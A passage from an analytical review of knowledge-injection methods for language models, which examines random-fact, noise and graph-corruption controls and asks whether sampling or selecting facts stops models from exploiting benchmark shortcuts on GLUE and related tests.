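The experiment suggests that SIFT's gains come from the added module. It doesn't show the same for knowledge graphs, because a parser analyses the sentence and adds no facts about the world. RoBERTa probably learns much of English grammar in pretraining, so a parser may add little. A fact that was missing from the pretraining data could help more. The result is most relevant to KAM-BERT, which received phrase boundaries and gained most on CoLA, and less relevant to KI-BERT.

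### Random facts and pure noise

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran the control with world facts, though not on GLUE. They fine-tuned and tested several existing systems with facts that match each text, and again with facts drawn at random from the same source. For three of the systems, they also tried replacing the knowledge with Gaussian noise, which is just random numbers. Each figure in the table, except the baselines, is an average over five seeds. The scores are F1, except for WiC, which uses accuracy.

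| System and task | No knowledge | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, types of entity (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, relations between entities (TACRED) | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | not tested |
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, financial terms | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| KeBioLM, names of diseases | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | not tested |
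| LUKE, reading questions (SQuAD) | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KnowBert, word senses (WiC) | not given | 69.53 | 69.25 | not tested |

In the 14 comparisons that Fu and colleagues report for these systems, scores were higher with random facts in seven, higher with matching facts in six, and tied in one, and they never differed by more than 0.8 points. In their table of noise results, they mislabel the scores of ERNIE and LUKE with matching facts as "Random", but this hardly matters because the two sets of scores differ by less than 0.1.

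The spread between seeds limits how much the matching facts could have contributed. On Open Entity, the standard deviations were 0.41 with matching facts and 0.31 with random ones, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.41²/5 + 0.31²/5) ≈ 0.23

ERNIE scored 0.04 points lower when fine-tuned with the right facts than with random ones. Two standard errors either way give a range from about 0.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so choosing the right facts in fine-tuning probably accounts for less than a quarter of ERNIE's 1.8-point lead over BERT. On TACRED, ERNIE scored lower than BERT with either kind of fact, and its scores varied by several points from seed to seed.

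Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treat all the injected knowledge as noise, and that noise can help in the same way as data augmentation, which slightly alters training examples to make them harder to memorise. They found a larger advantage for matching facts when they used a smaller, cleaner set of concepts, as the next section discusses.

The remaining gain may have causes other than noise. ERNIE and LUKE also learned about entities in an earlier round of pretraining, which Fu and colleagues left unchanged, so their weights may already have held some real knowledge before the facts were replaced. K-BERT is a cleaner case because it receives its facts only in fine-tuning, and there too noise did nearly as well as facts. But Fu and colleagues took the BERT scores from earlier papers, so part of K-BERT's lead over BERT could come from differences in training.

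The results suggest that K-BERT's gains are more likely to come from noise, the added module or better training than from the content of the facts. For ERNIE and LUKE, they show only that the facts supplied in fine-tuning made little difference. There is no sign here that any of the five systems exploited patterns in those facts, since removing the patterns barely lowered their scores.

### Corrupting the facts after training

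Raman and colleagues trained two graph networks, RN and MHGRN, alongside BERT on the real ConceptNet. They then froze the models and altered every link in the graph. The result cited in the last section, that accuracy hardly changes when the facts do, holds only for OpenBookQA. On CommonsenseQA, the simple corruptions eliminated the whole gain.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
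|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained without a graph | 53.41 | 53.41 | 62.00 | 62.00 |
| Original graph | 56.87 | 57.21 | 66.80 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped between links | 53.42 | 53.42 | 67.00 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced by implausible ones | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
| Links redirected to other concepts | 53.42 | 52.22 | 66.60 | 67.00 |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.21 | 51.00 | 66.80 | 67.60 |
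| Implausible relations chosen by a search | 55.21 | 55.52 | 67.30 | 67.70 |
| Output of the graph network set to zero | 53.10 | 53.99 | 64.80 | 66.40 |

On OpenBookQA, deleting almost all of the graph left RN's accuracy unchanged and lowered MHGRN's by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500. The trained models therefore needed neither the facts nor the number of links. Even with the graph network's output set to zero, RN kept 58 percent of its gain over plain BERT and MHGRN kept 73 percent. Much of the benefit must have arisen during training, perhaps because BERT learned better weights alongside the extra module, or because the plain BERT was poorly trained. This favours the last of the three explanations, though it can't separate the module's effect from that of the training.

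On CommonsenseQA, the trained models did rely on the graph. RN and MHGRN lost their whole gain when relations were swapped, which suggests that they used the types of relation. A model that counted links regardless of type would have lost nothing, because swapping relations doesn't change the number of links. The loss would occur if the models understood the facts, but also if they exploited the way the test's creators chose the answers from ConceptNet. The results call for some caution because three different corruptions gave RN exactly the same accuracy, 53.42 percent, which is odd for averages over three runs.

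Raman and colleagues also trained a program to replace relations in the graph with implausible ones while keeping the model's answers as accurate as possible. For example, the altered graph could link "print" to "handwritten" by the relation "not desires" instead of "antonym". On CommonsenseQA, RN and MHGRN still kept slightly more than half of their gain. The models can thus benefit from facts that make no sense to people, but because the program selected changes that preserve accuracy, the result does not show what usually happens.

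*Drop Redundant, Shrink Irrelevant* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) seems to point the other way. The researchers replaced the entities that ERNIE and KnowBert receive with entities of a different type, and F1 kept falling as the share of wrong entities rose from zero to 100 percent. Yet Fu and colleagues found that random facts did not harm either system.

The conflict could come from differences in when the knowledge was randomized or which dataset was used. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their models with random facts, so the models could learn to ignore them. If Zhang and colleagues made the swap only at test time, their models would have kept relying on the entities, like the model in the invented example whose probability of a right answer fell to 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues' paper doesn't specify when the swap took place or which dataset it used, so this is a guess.

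The kind of error may also matter. A random fact may merely be irrelevant, but an entity of the wrong type is misleading. For example, if a model has to judge whether a name refers to a person, a vector for a city pushes it towards the wrong answer. Models did worse with false knowledge both in Raman and colleagues' tests on CommonsenseQA and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but neither result proves that the true facts had raised the score. On GLUE, Zhang and colleagues' own version of ERNIE, built on RoBERTa, averaged 84.5, compared with 86.4 for RoBERTa alone.

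The "real" facts in these comparisons also have limited relevance to the text. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which TagMe, the program that ERNIE uses to link names to entities, reached an F1 of only 0.37 to 0.72. When Raman and colleagues asked people to rate the ConceptNet paths that MHGRN relied on most, the original paths scored about 0.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters judged few questions and often disagreed. But if many of the retrieved facts have little to do with the text, that would help explain why random ones work as well. The controls would then point to a problem with retrieval, and better facts might still help.

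### How much of the graph the model absorbs

Fu and colleagues left open whether ERNIE had already absorbed useful facts in pretraining. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, examined that stage in ERNIE and K-Adapter. They compared each entity's vector before and after the knowledge training, and trained a small network to reproduce the new vector from the old vectors of the entity and its neighbours in the graph. At the centre of this network is a weighted sum:

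Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *W* *x*ⱼ, with Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ = 1

where *x*ⱼ is a transformed version of the old vector of entity *j*, *W* is a matrix that the network learns, and the sum covers entity *i* and its neighbours. If *a*ᵢⱼ is above 0.1, the new vector for *i* draws noticeably on *j*, and Hou and colleagues count the triple that connects them as integrated.

By this measure, each model integrated only about 20 to 30 percent of the triples. K-Adapter integrated fewer than 0.01 percent of the triples about when people were born or died. Repeating a fact in more training sentences did not help, as the correlation between the number of sentences and the weight was –0.0055.

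The overall percentage depends on the threshold of 0.1, which Hou and colleagues chose by rule of thumb. Because the weights for each entity add up to 1, at most nine of its neighbours can have weights above the threshold. An entity with 100 neighbours could therefore have at most 9 percent of its links counted, however much the model had learned about it.

Hou and colleagues' second experiment doesn't depend on reading the weights so literally. They repeated the knowledge training without the facts their method had classed as not integrated, then fine-tuned the models on two tests of entity types. The table gives the F1 scores.

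| Model | Knowledge kept | Open Entity | FIGER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | All | 73.19 | 71.13 |
| ERNIE | 62% of entity vectors | 74.62 | 70.60 |
| K-Adapter | All | 75.94 | 76.69 |
| K-Adapter | 10% of training sentences | 75.95 | 76.59 |

K-Adapter did just as well with a tenth of the text. When Hou and colleagues removed the integrated facts and kept the others, the models did worse. The content of a small part of the knowledge therefore seems to matter, which gives the first explanation some support. A random control would give stronger support, but Hou and colleagues did not train either model on false facts. Still, K-Adapter's scores are unlikely to depend on most of what it received.

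### Random entries for a small model and a large one

Large language models usually get extra knowledge in the prompt, without further training. This makes the control easier to run, since the model hasn't adapted to either real or random facts. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compares such a model with a smaller, fine-tuned one. Both models had to decide which of 19 values, such as security or tradition, a sentence from a news article or political manifesto expresses.

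Their knowledge base has 58 short entries that define the values and explain how to tell them apart. For each sentence, the system adds the two entries that most resemble the input. In the control, it adds two random entries instead. Yeste and Rosso retrained DeBERTa-v3-base, a successor to BERT, with random entries throughout. For Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, they changed only the prompt. The table gives the two parts of the gain in points of F1, averaged over the 19 values.

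| Model and surrounding text | Random – none | Relevant – random |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, whole document | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma, no surrounding text | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemma, neighbouring sentences | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma, whole document | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Nine-tenths of DeBERTa's gain came from random entries, and the additional gain from relevant entries was not significant with any of the three seeds. Gemma's gain came mainly from relevant entries. If Yeste and Rosso had reported only the total gain, the two models would have looked alike.

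The knowledge may still have helped DeBERTa, despite its result. All 58 entries describe the labels, and each recurs many times in training, so DeBERTa could learn the definitions whichever two entries it saw at a time. Yeste and Rosso favour this explanation, but they didn't test unrelated text or noise, so they can't rule out that any extra input would have helped. Fu and colleagues' control is stricter in this respect because it uses Gaussian noise, which contains no information about the task.

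Random text can also contain the answer by accident, which would make the real text look less useful than it is. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) proposes controls for text in a prompt: shuffling its sentences, replacing important names with labels such as "Entity-1", or substituting a passage of equal length about something else. It also recommends measuring how many of the right names still appear in the substitute.

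### Triples in the prompt

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) applies a similar control to triples from a knowledge graph. Every prompt contains 50 triples, including the chain of facts that leads to the answer. The experiment replaces a growing share of the other triples with ones from an unrelated question. This made no measurable difference, whether the answer required one fact or several, even on questions the model could not answer without the graph. But the graph did help, compared with a prompt that supplied no facts, when the model was instructed to use only the facts supplied.

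The paper concludes that the gains depend on whether the triples contain the answer. This suggests that, at least for questions of this kind, the gains come from the content of the knowledge rather than the extra input. However, this is a modest use of knowledge, because a model may need to do little more than find the answer in the prompt. GLUE's inference tasks don't have answers that a model can find this way.

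Not every model makes good use of the triples it gets. Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, asked three language models to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery research. They supplied 15 to 18 triples about each problem, or random triples instead, and measured

recall = objects mentioned in the answer / objects in the supplied triples

Recall was 0.290 higher with real triples than with random ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.038 higher for Llama 3.1 70B and only 0.008 higher for Mistral 7B. Gemini used relevant facts much more readily than irrelevant ones, while Mistral used both almost equally. All three models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

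This is evidence that Gemini responds to the content of the triples, but not that its proposals improved. Sourav and colleagues made the triples from descriptions of the same problems, so a model might mention some of the objects without having seen the triples. The only expert assessment covered five examples.

In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task with a definite answer, counting the links that separate two nodes in a graph. They compared readable graphs, shuffled graphs and no graph, and report that existing systems for feeding graphs to language models still fail at this task. So even a large model may be given the necessary facts but be unable to use their structure.

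### Does noise itself help large models?

Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding random documents to a prompt could raise a language model's accuracy by up to about 35 percent. If this effect held generally, it would support the idea that injected knowledge can help merely by acting as noise. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and traced much of it to how the original study ran its models.

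The original prompt gave Llama 3 8B a passage that contained the answer and asked for a response of at most five tokens (words or parts of words). The output was cut off after 15 tokens. The model answered 14.6 percent of the questions correctly with this prompt, and 68.7 percent when Mazuryk and colleagues added 12 random passages. But without the random passages, nearly three-quarters of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer.

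They then used the model's normal chat format, dropped the five-token rule and allowed 100 tokens. Llama 3 now scored 87.0 percent with the right passage alone and 85.4 percent with 12 random passages added. The four other models they tested also showed no meaningful gain. With a differently worded instruction, one of them, Qwen2.5, gained about two points from 14 random passages, but the others did not improve.

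Related passages that lacked the answer lowered accuracy more than random ones did. In the original setup, one related passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5 to 42.8 percent, while one random passage lowered it to 48.8 percent. This fits the idea that Zhang and colleagues' wrong entities hurt performance because they were misleading.

The apparent benefit of noise therefore came largely from an unfairly weak baseline. This could also explain some gains in smaller models. Researchers should retrain BERT under the same conditions before crediting noise with K-BERT's lead over it.

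## Does injecting only a sample of the knowledge prevent gaming?

If a model can exploit patterns in the facts it receives, one precaution is to give it fewer facts. Zi and colleagues, who warned of such patterns, propose a training method called Recap, Deliberate, and Respond (RDR), which injects a random 10 percent of the available knowledge. Their models scored slightly higher on GLUE with RDR, but the researchers did not test whether the sampling prevented gaming. Random sampling is probably a poor safeguard, because it hinders a model that relies on a single relevant fact more than one that relies on counting facts. There is better evidence for choosing facts by relevance, though on GLUE this has mostly repaired damage caused by the injection.

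### How RDR works

RDR trains a model on three objectives at once. In the Recap step, a language model turns the text *x* into a paraphrase *x*′, and the paraphrase loss PL measures how far *x*′ departs from the original. In the Deliberate step, the system looks up the part of the knowledge graph around the concepts in the text, *KG*ₓ, and combines the vectors of those concepts into one, for example by averaging them. The graph loss GEL is supposed to measure how badly the vectors predict which concepts have links between them. In the Respond step, a classifier uses the paraphrase and the graph vector to produce an answer *z*. The answer loss RL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label *y*, so it is 0.22 for a probability of 80 percent and 1.20 for 30 percent. Training minimises the sum:

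*L* = PL(*x*′, *x*) + GEL(*x*, *KG*ₓ) + RL(*z*, *y*)

The facts come from five sources, including ConceptNet, WordNet and DBpedia (a database drawn from Wikipedia). Zi and colleagues extracted about 300,000 small graphs for the GLUE texts and used at most 10 percent of this material.

They argue that the combined loss stops a model from exploiting statistical patterns and makes it learn the meaning of the text and the facts. But neither the paraphrase loss nor the graph loss depends on the label, so a model could preserve everything in the text and the graph while its classifier still based the answer on the number of shared words. The paraphrase loss also doesn't require a paraphrase. It compares the output with the words of the original text, so an exact copy gets the lowest possible loss.

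The graph loss has a more basic problem. The system predicts a link between two concepts if their vectors lie within a certain distance of each other, and Zi and colleagues then score the predictions with measures such as the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/*N*) Σ 1/rankᵢ

Rankᵢ is the position of the right concept in the model's list of guesses for link *i*. The MRR is 1 if the right concept always comes first and 0.1 if it always comes tenth. It rises as predictions improve, but the formula adds it to a total that training tries to reduce, so RDR, taken literally, rewards bad predictions. Gradient-based training couldn't use the MRR anyway, because a tiny change to the vectors usually doesn't change the ranking. Zi and colleagues presumably used some other loss, such as the one that normally trains TransE vectors, but they don't describe it.

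The distance rule also treats every kind of link between concepts the same way. The graphs contain antonyms as well as synonyms, so the rule would pull "hot" and "cold" together as if they had the same meaning, even though a model needs to tell opposites from synonyms to judge contradictions.

Zi and colleagues are also unclear about when the system draws its sample. In their results they write that they chose a random 10 percent of the graph for each training run, but in their conclusion they refer to each training iteration. If a fact is relevant to 30 training items, the model has a 10 percent chance of seeing it with a single sample for the whole run, but a 96 percent chance of seeing it at least once with a new sample at every step. Sampling at every step would work more like dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't depend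 on any one of them.

### The results on GLUE

Zi and colleagues tested RDR on six of the nine tasks with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The table gives accuracy on the development sets. The last row gives the accuracy that *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced that model, reports for the base version without added knowledge.

| Model | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | QNLI | QQP | WNLI | MRPC | RTE |
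|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.44 | 83.52 | 90.49 | 90.10 | 54.92 | 82.11 | 66.06 |
| BERT with RDR | 83.31 | 84.47 | 91.25 | 90.78 | 56.33 | 82.86 | 67.87 |
| RoBERTa | 85.07 | 85.19 | 91.06 | 90.17 | 56.33 | 86.03 | 62.81 |
| RoBERTa with RDR | 85.78 | 85.95 | 91.85 | 90.96 | 57.75 | 86.76 | 63.53 |
| ALBERT | 84.34 | 85.32 | 90.60 | 90.25 | 57.75 | 86.27 | 66.06 |
| ALBERT with RDR | 85.03 | 85.82 | 91.18 | 90.74 | 59.15 | 87.00 | 66.43 |
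| RoBERTa, as published in 2019 | 87.6 | not given | 92.8 | 91.9 | not given | 90.2 | 78.7 |

RDR scored higher in all 21 comparisons, by 0.85 points on average. On the small tasks, the gains amount to very few items. Each of the three models gained exactly one item out of 71 on WNLI, which only brought BERT up to the score of a program that always gives the more common answer. The largest gain in the table, BERT's 1.81 points on RTE, is five items out of 277. RoBERTa gained two RTE items and ALBERT gained one.

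The gains on the large tasks are less likely to be due to chance. BERT got about 85 more items right on MNLI's matched set and about 275 more on QQP. When Yu and colleagues trained plain RoBERTa with several seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on MNLI and 0.1 on QQP. If RDR's scores vary about as much, the difference between two averages, each over two runs, has a standard error of about the same size. That is well below RoBERTa's gains of 0.71 points on MNLI and 0.79 on QQP.

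However, the two runs may not have been independent. All 18 scores on WNLI, MRPC and RTE correspond, within rounding, to a whole number of right answers. If each score were the average of two different runs, about half of them should correspond to a number ending in a half, such as 183.5 when one run gets 183 items right and the other gets 184. Perhaps both runs used the same seed and gave identical results, or perhaps the table shows single runs. Either way, the table would not show how much the scores vary.

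A larger problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that RoBERTa with RDR scored lower than ordinary RoBERTa on every task for which both figures exist, by 0.9 points on QQP, 1.8 on MNLI and 15 on RTE. Yu and colleagues' plain RoBERTa scored 87.7 on MNLI and 79.0 on RTE, about as well as the published model.

The likely reason is that Zi and colleagues stopped training after one epoch, a single pass through the training examples. RoBERTa's developers allowed up to ten, kept the best point in each run and reported the median of five seeds. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so one epoch in batches of eight updates the model's weights only about 310 times. After so little training, a method that just speeds up learning looks the same as one that makes the final model better. RDR could well speed up learning, because its three losses give the model more feedback from each example than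 a single loss would.

### What Zi and colleagues did not test

The model's higher scores with only a random 10 percent of the knowledge don't show that RDR resists gaming, although Zi and colleagues take them as evidence that it does. The gain could come from the paraphrase loss or the added module, in which case it would appear with 10 percent of the facts, all of them or none. The controls with random and meaningless knowledge make this a serious possibility for models of this size.

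To show that sampling prevents gaming, researchers would first need a model that games the benchmark. They could train the same system with all the knowledge, look for a higher GLUE score and a lower score on an out-of-distribution test such as HANS or PAWS, and then check whether sampling closes the gap. Zi and colleagues report neither a run with all the knowledge nor an out-of-distribution test.

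They also report no runs with random facts or with one of the three losses removed, so we can't tell which part of RDR produced the gain. In the introduction, they promise example inferences to illustrate the model's understanding, but the paper contains none. A March 2024 revision adds no experiments, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication.

### What sampling does to a count

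The earlier example of a program that only counts links can help to predict what sampling would do. As before, half of the pairs are entailments, which have 20 links on average, and the other pairs have 10. Suppose this time that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. If the system keeps each link with probability *q*, the counts still follow a Poisson distribution, but the means fall to 20*q* and 10*q*. The best rule is then to answer "entailment" when the number of links *n* satisfies

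*n* > 10*q* / ln 2 ≈ 14.4*q*

The table compares this rule with the honest use of a single fact. In the last column, each item has one decisive fact. The model answers correctly if the sample includes that fact and otherwise guesses between two answers, so its accuracy is *q* + (1 – *q*)/2.

| Share of facts kept | Average links | Links needed to answer "entailment" | Accuracy from counting | Accuracy from one decisive fact |
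|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 and 10 | 15 | 90.6% | 100% |
| 85% | 17 and 8.5 | 13 | 88.7% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 10 and 5 | 8 | 82.3% | 75.0% |
| 25% | 5 and 2.5 | 4 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 2 and 1 | 2 | 66.5% | 55.0% |

Sampling weakens the shortcut, but it weakens legitimate use of the knowledge more. With a tenth of the links, counting is right about two-thirds of the time instead of nine-tenths, so it keeps 41 percent of its advantage over guessing. A model that needs one particular fact keeps only 10 percent of its advantage, because sampling is as likely to drop a useful fact as a useless one. If an answer depends on two facts together, both will be in the sample only 1 percent of the time.

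Counting holds up better because the evidence is spread over many links. As the sample shrinks, the gap between the two means shrinks in proportion to *q*, but the spread of the counts shrinks only in proportion to √*q*. The ratio of the gap to the spread is therefore

(20*q* – 10*q*) / √(15*q*) ≈ 2.6√*q*

With a tenth of the facts, this ratio is still almost a third of its original value. A useful fact could also be more likely to remain in the sample if the graph contains it several times in different words. With three equivalent triples, the chance that at least one remains is 27 percent.

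The example isn't a model of RDR. If RDR averages the concept vectors, its classifier doesn't receive the number of links directly. The average may still contain some information about that number, because an average of many unrelated vectors tends to be shorter than an average of a few. For unrelated vectors of length 1, the average of 10 has a length of about 0.32, and the average of 20 has a length of about 0.22.

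The effect of sampling also depends heavily on what the model receives at test time, which Zi and colleagues don't specify. Suppose a model learns from 10 percent samples that two or more links mean entailment, and is then tested with the full graph. Almost every pair then has at least two links, so the rule is right only half the time. Sampling only in training would break this particular shortcut, but it could also disrupt whatever the model had properly learned about using facts.

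### Choosing the facts instead of drawing them at random

Zhang and colleagues, who also tested ERNIE and KnowBert with wrong entities, worry instead that models already learn a good deal about common entities in pretraining, so that further facts about them introduce errors without adding anything new. When they grouped test items by how often the entities occur in Wikipedia, ERNIE and KnowBert did not always beat plain BERT on items with the most frequent entities, and sometimes did slightly worse.

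Their remedy, selective injection, first draws 85 percent of the entities at random as candidates. It then picks among them with probabilities that favour entities that are rare or closely connected to the rest of the text:

*P*(*e*) ∝ I[DF(*e*) < 100] + 0.5 × min(20, max(5, *S*(*e*)))

DF(*e*) is the number of documents that mention the entity, and the first term is 1 if DF(*e*) is below 100 and 0 otherwise. *S*(*e*) is the number of other entities in the text that are within six links of *e* in the graph. An entity that is not selected still has a 15 percent chance of being injected.

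With these settings, the rule mostly favours well-connected entities, and rarity has little effect. In a text with at most five other entities, the second term is 2.5 for every entity, so a rare entity scores 3.5 and a common one 2.5. In a longer text, a common entity with 20 neighbours scores 10, almost three times as much as a rare one with few neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues combine it with spectral regularisation, which acts during fine-tuning. They collect the model's output vectors for a batch of 32 items in a matrix and break it down into independent directions. Then they add a small penalty for the weakest direction, on the theory that it mostly carries irrelevant knowledge:

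*L*ₛᵣ = 0.001 × σ²

where σ is the smallest singular value, a measure of how much the vectors vary in that direction.

The table gives the results on the GLUE development sets without WNLI. The averages count MNLI's two sets separately, as Zhang and colleagues do.

| Model | GLUE average | RTE | Average without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no added knowledge | 86.4 | 78.7 | 87.4 |
| ERNIE, built on RoBERTa | 84.5 | 69.5 | 86.4 |
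| ERNIE with selective injection | 85.4 | 75.6 | 86.7 |
| ERNIE with selection and regularisation | 86.0 | 76.5 | 87.2 |

Selection recovered about half of what ERNIE had lost, and regularisation recovered most of the rest. But three-quarters of the improvement from selection comes from RTE, where a gain of 6.1 points means 17 more correct answers. RTE scores also vary the most between seeds, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much theirs varied. On the other tasks together, selection added about a quarter of a point.

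Even the best version of ERNIE scored slightly below RoBERTa. Seven of RoBERTa's scores exactly match those published in 2019, so Zhang and colleagues probably reused them, and part of the gap could come from differences in training. They conclude that GLUE's tasks depend more on knowledge of language than on facts, and present selection as a way to limit the harm when nobody knows in advance whether a task needs facts.

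The original *ERNIE* paper (2019) had reached a similar view after comparing its model with BERT on GLUE's test sets. The two models scored nearly the same on the large tasks, with 84.0 for ERNIE and 84.6 for BERT on MNLI's matched items. ERNIE was 2.4 points better on RTE and 2.6 points worse on STS-B. The paper concluded that "GLUE does not require external knowledge for language representation". If so, a safeguard that works on GLUE can at best return a model to the score it would have had without the added facts.

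Selective injection only limited the damage on GLUE, but it raised ERNIE's score from below RoBERTa's to above it on two tests where facts about entities matter. On TACRED, where a model has to identify the relation between two named things, RoBERTa had an F1 of 71.3, ERNIE 70.1 and ERNIE with selective injection 72.6. Regularisation added almost nothing there. On Open Entity, RoBERTa scored 76.2, ERNIE 75.6 and ERNIE with selective injection 76.7.

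Zhang and colleagues did not compare their chosen entities with a random sample of the same size, so the improvement could come from which entities they chose or from injecting fewer of them. They also looked for harm from redundant or wrong facts, not for shortcuts.

### Does less knowledge work better?

In *KEHRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared injecting BERT-base with facts about all entities, only rare ones or only frequent ones. One of their four tests was SST-2, GLUE's film-review task.

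| Facts injected about | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No entities | 93.5 |
| All entities | 92.5 |
| Frequent entities only | 94.0 |
| Rare entities only | 95.8 |

The order was the same on the other three tests, and using all entities always came last. This fits the idea that too much knowledge does harm. Strangely, though, facts about rare and frequent entities each helped on their own but hurt in combination. The best result also looks too high, because it would put BERT-base a point above the published 94.8 for RoBERTa-base on a task that seldom requires facts about obscure entities. Li and colleagues don't report how many runs these figures come from.

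KEHRL, the system they built in response, learns which entities and triples to inject. It gets a reward whenever the model correctly predicts words hidden in ordinary text. The reward doesn't depend on any benchmark's labels, so it can't favour facts merely because they correlate with the right label, an advantage that Li and colleagues don't discuss. A developer who instead chooses facts by their effect on a GLUE development score may select the ones that a model can exploit.

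Fu and colleagues varied the number of Wikidata triples they appended to BERT's input text, and compared matching triples with random ones, a control that the other studies lack. At the lowest setting, each entity in the text had a 10 percent chance of getting one triple. On both of their tests, the advantage of matching triples over random ones tended to shrink as the number of triples grew. A model of BERT's size therefore seems to make better use of a few facts than of many. This is the best argument for injecting a small sample, but it has nothing to do with gaming.

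They then replaced each entity's Wikidata triples with a single, more general triple, such as (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal). The new triples are based on WordNet, which has 117,000 concepts, while Wikidata has more than 80 million entities. The table gives F1 scores with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Test | BERT, no knowledge | Random concepts | Matching concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel (relations) | 84.89 | 83.43 ± 0.62 | 87.34 ± 0.06 |
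| TACRED (relations) | 66.00 | 61.04 ± 8.84 | 66.54 ± 1.36 |
| Open Entity (types) | 73.56 | 75.09 ± 0.53 | 75.47 ± 0.44 |

On FewRel, random concepts lowered the score by 1.5 points, and matching concepts gave a score 3.9 points higher than random ones. The standard error of that 3.9-point difference is about 0.3, so the content of the knowledge clearly mattered. On TACRED, the same difference has a standard error of about 4 points because the runs with random concepts varied so much, and on Open Entity the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. Fu and colleagues conclude that pruning the source is essential, but their evidence comes mainly from one dataset. The new triples also differ from the old ones in kind as well as number.

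The FewRel result doesn't rule out a shortcut either. If a model learns that one entity is a river and the other a sea, it may guess the relation between them without reading the sentence. Random concepts would remove both that cue and the useful knowledge.

FewRel also shows a more precise way to handle a suspected leak. Its creators built it by matching sentences with facts in Wikidata, the graph that ERNIE uses. ERNIE's developers therefore removed the related facts before pretraining, and their model still beat BERT by 3.4 points. A random 10 percent sample would have kept about a tenth of the leaked facts and discarded nine-tenths of everything else. The same approach could help with CommonsenseQA, whose creators drew most of the answer options from ConceptNet.

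The number of triples seems to matter much less for large language models that read them in the prompt. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, F1 on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.752 when the prompt contained only the facts needed for the answer and 0.730 when it contained up to 200 triples, a difference within the margin of error. F1 fell much further when the needed facts were missing. When models could also draw on their own knowledge, it was 0.627 with the right set of triples, 0.231 with a set about something else and 0.299 with no triples. Random sampling would usually remove needed facts, since a 10 percent sample keeps any one of them only one time in ten. These results come from question answering, so they are weak evidence of how pruning would affect GLUE scores.

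### Corrupting the input during training

Developers can also alter knowledge slightly each time the model sees it, instead of withholding it. ERNIE's developers did this during pretraining in 2019. For 5 percent of the words linked to an entity, they substituted a random entity, and for another 15 percent they hid the link. The model had to recover the right entity, which was meant to help it cope with the entity linker's mistakes. This training may be one reason why random entities did so little harm to ERNIE in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

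Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, apply a similar idea to large language models that learn facts from documents. Such models learn by predicting each word from the ones before it. A specialised manual may state a fact only once, so the model reads the same sentence again in every epoch and can latch on to accidental patterns in its wording. The researchers therefore replace some of the words that the model reads but not the words that it has to predict:

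*L* = –Σ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *s̃*₁, …, *s̃*ₜ₋₁)

Here *s*ₜ is the correct next word and *s̃* is the corrupted text. In one example, the model reads "Michael ensures continues to lead product development" instead of "Michael Chen continues to lead product development", but still has to predict "Chen" after "Michael". The method draws new replacements in every epoch.

The table shows the percentage of questions about the documents that three models answered correctly, averaged over four collections of text, including two technical manuals and descriptions of invented companies.

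| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Random words | Mask symbols | Plausible words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.8 | 17.6 | 27.7 | 25.9 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 11.3 |

Corruption helped Mistral a great deal and the other two models by at most about two points. Qwen and Llama did worse when the researchers replaced words with plausible alternatives than they did with ordinary training, perhaps because a plausible replacement can turn a true statement into a false one. On the invented companies, Mistral did best when the researchers replaced 15 to 30 percent of the words, and replacing half of them at random lost most of the benefit.

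Pulivarthi and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker spurious patterns. As evidence, they show that the error on held-out questions starts to rise after about seven epochs with ordinary training but stays stable with corruption. That is a sign of less overfitting, but held-out questions of the same kind can't reveal a shortcut. The researchers ran no tests in which a suspected pattern stops working.

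Their explanation also gives little support to RDR. They say corruption helps because the model never sees the same input twice, but Zi and colleagues trained for one epoch, so their models saw each example only once anyway. A pattern spread over a whole input, such as word overlap or the number of links, can also survive moderate corruption. In the counting example, a program that loses 15 percent of the links is still right 89 percent of the time.

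## Does filtering or reweighting training examples remove shortcuts?

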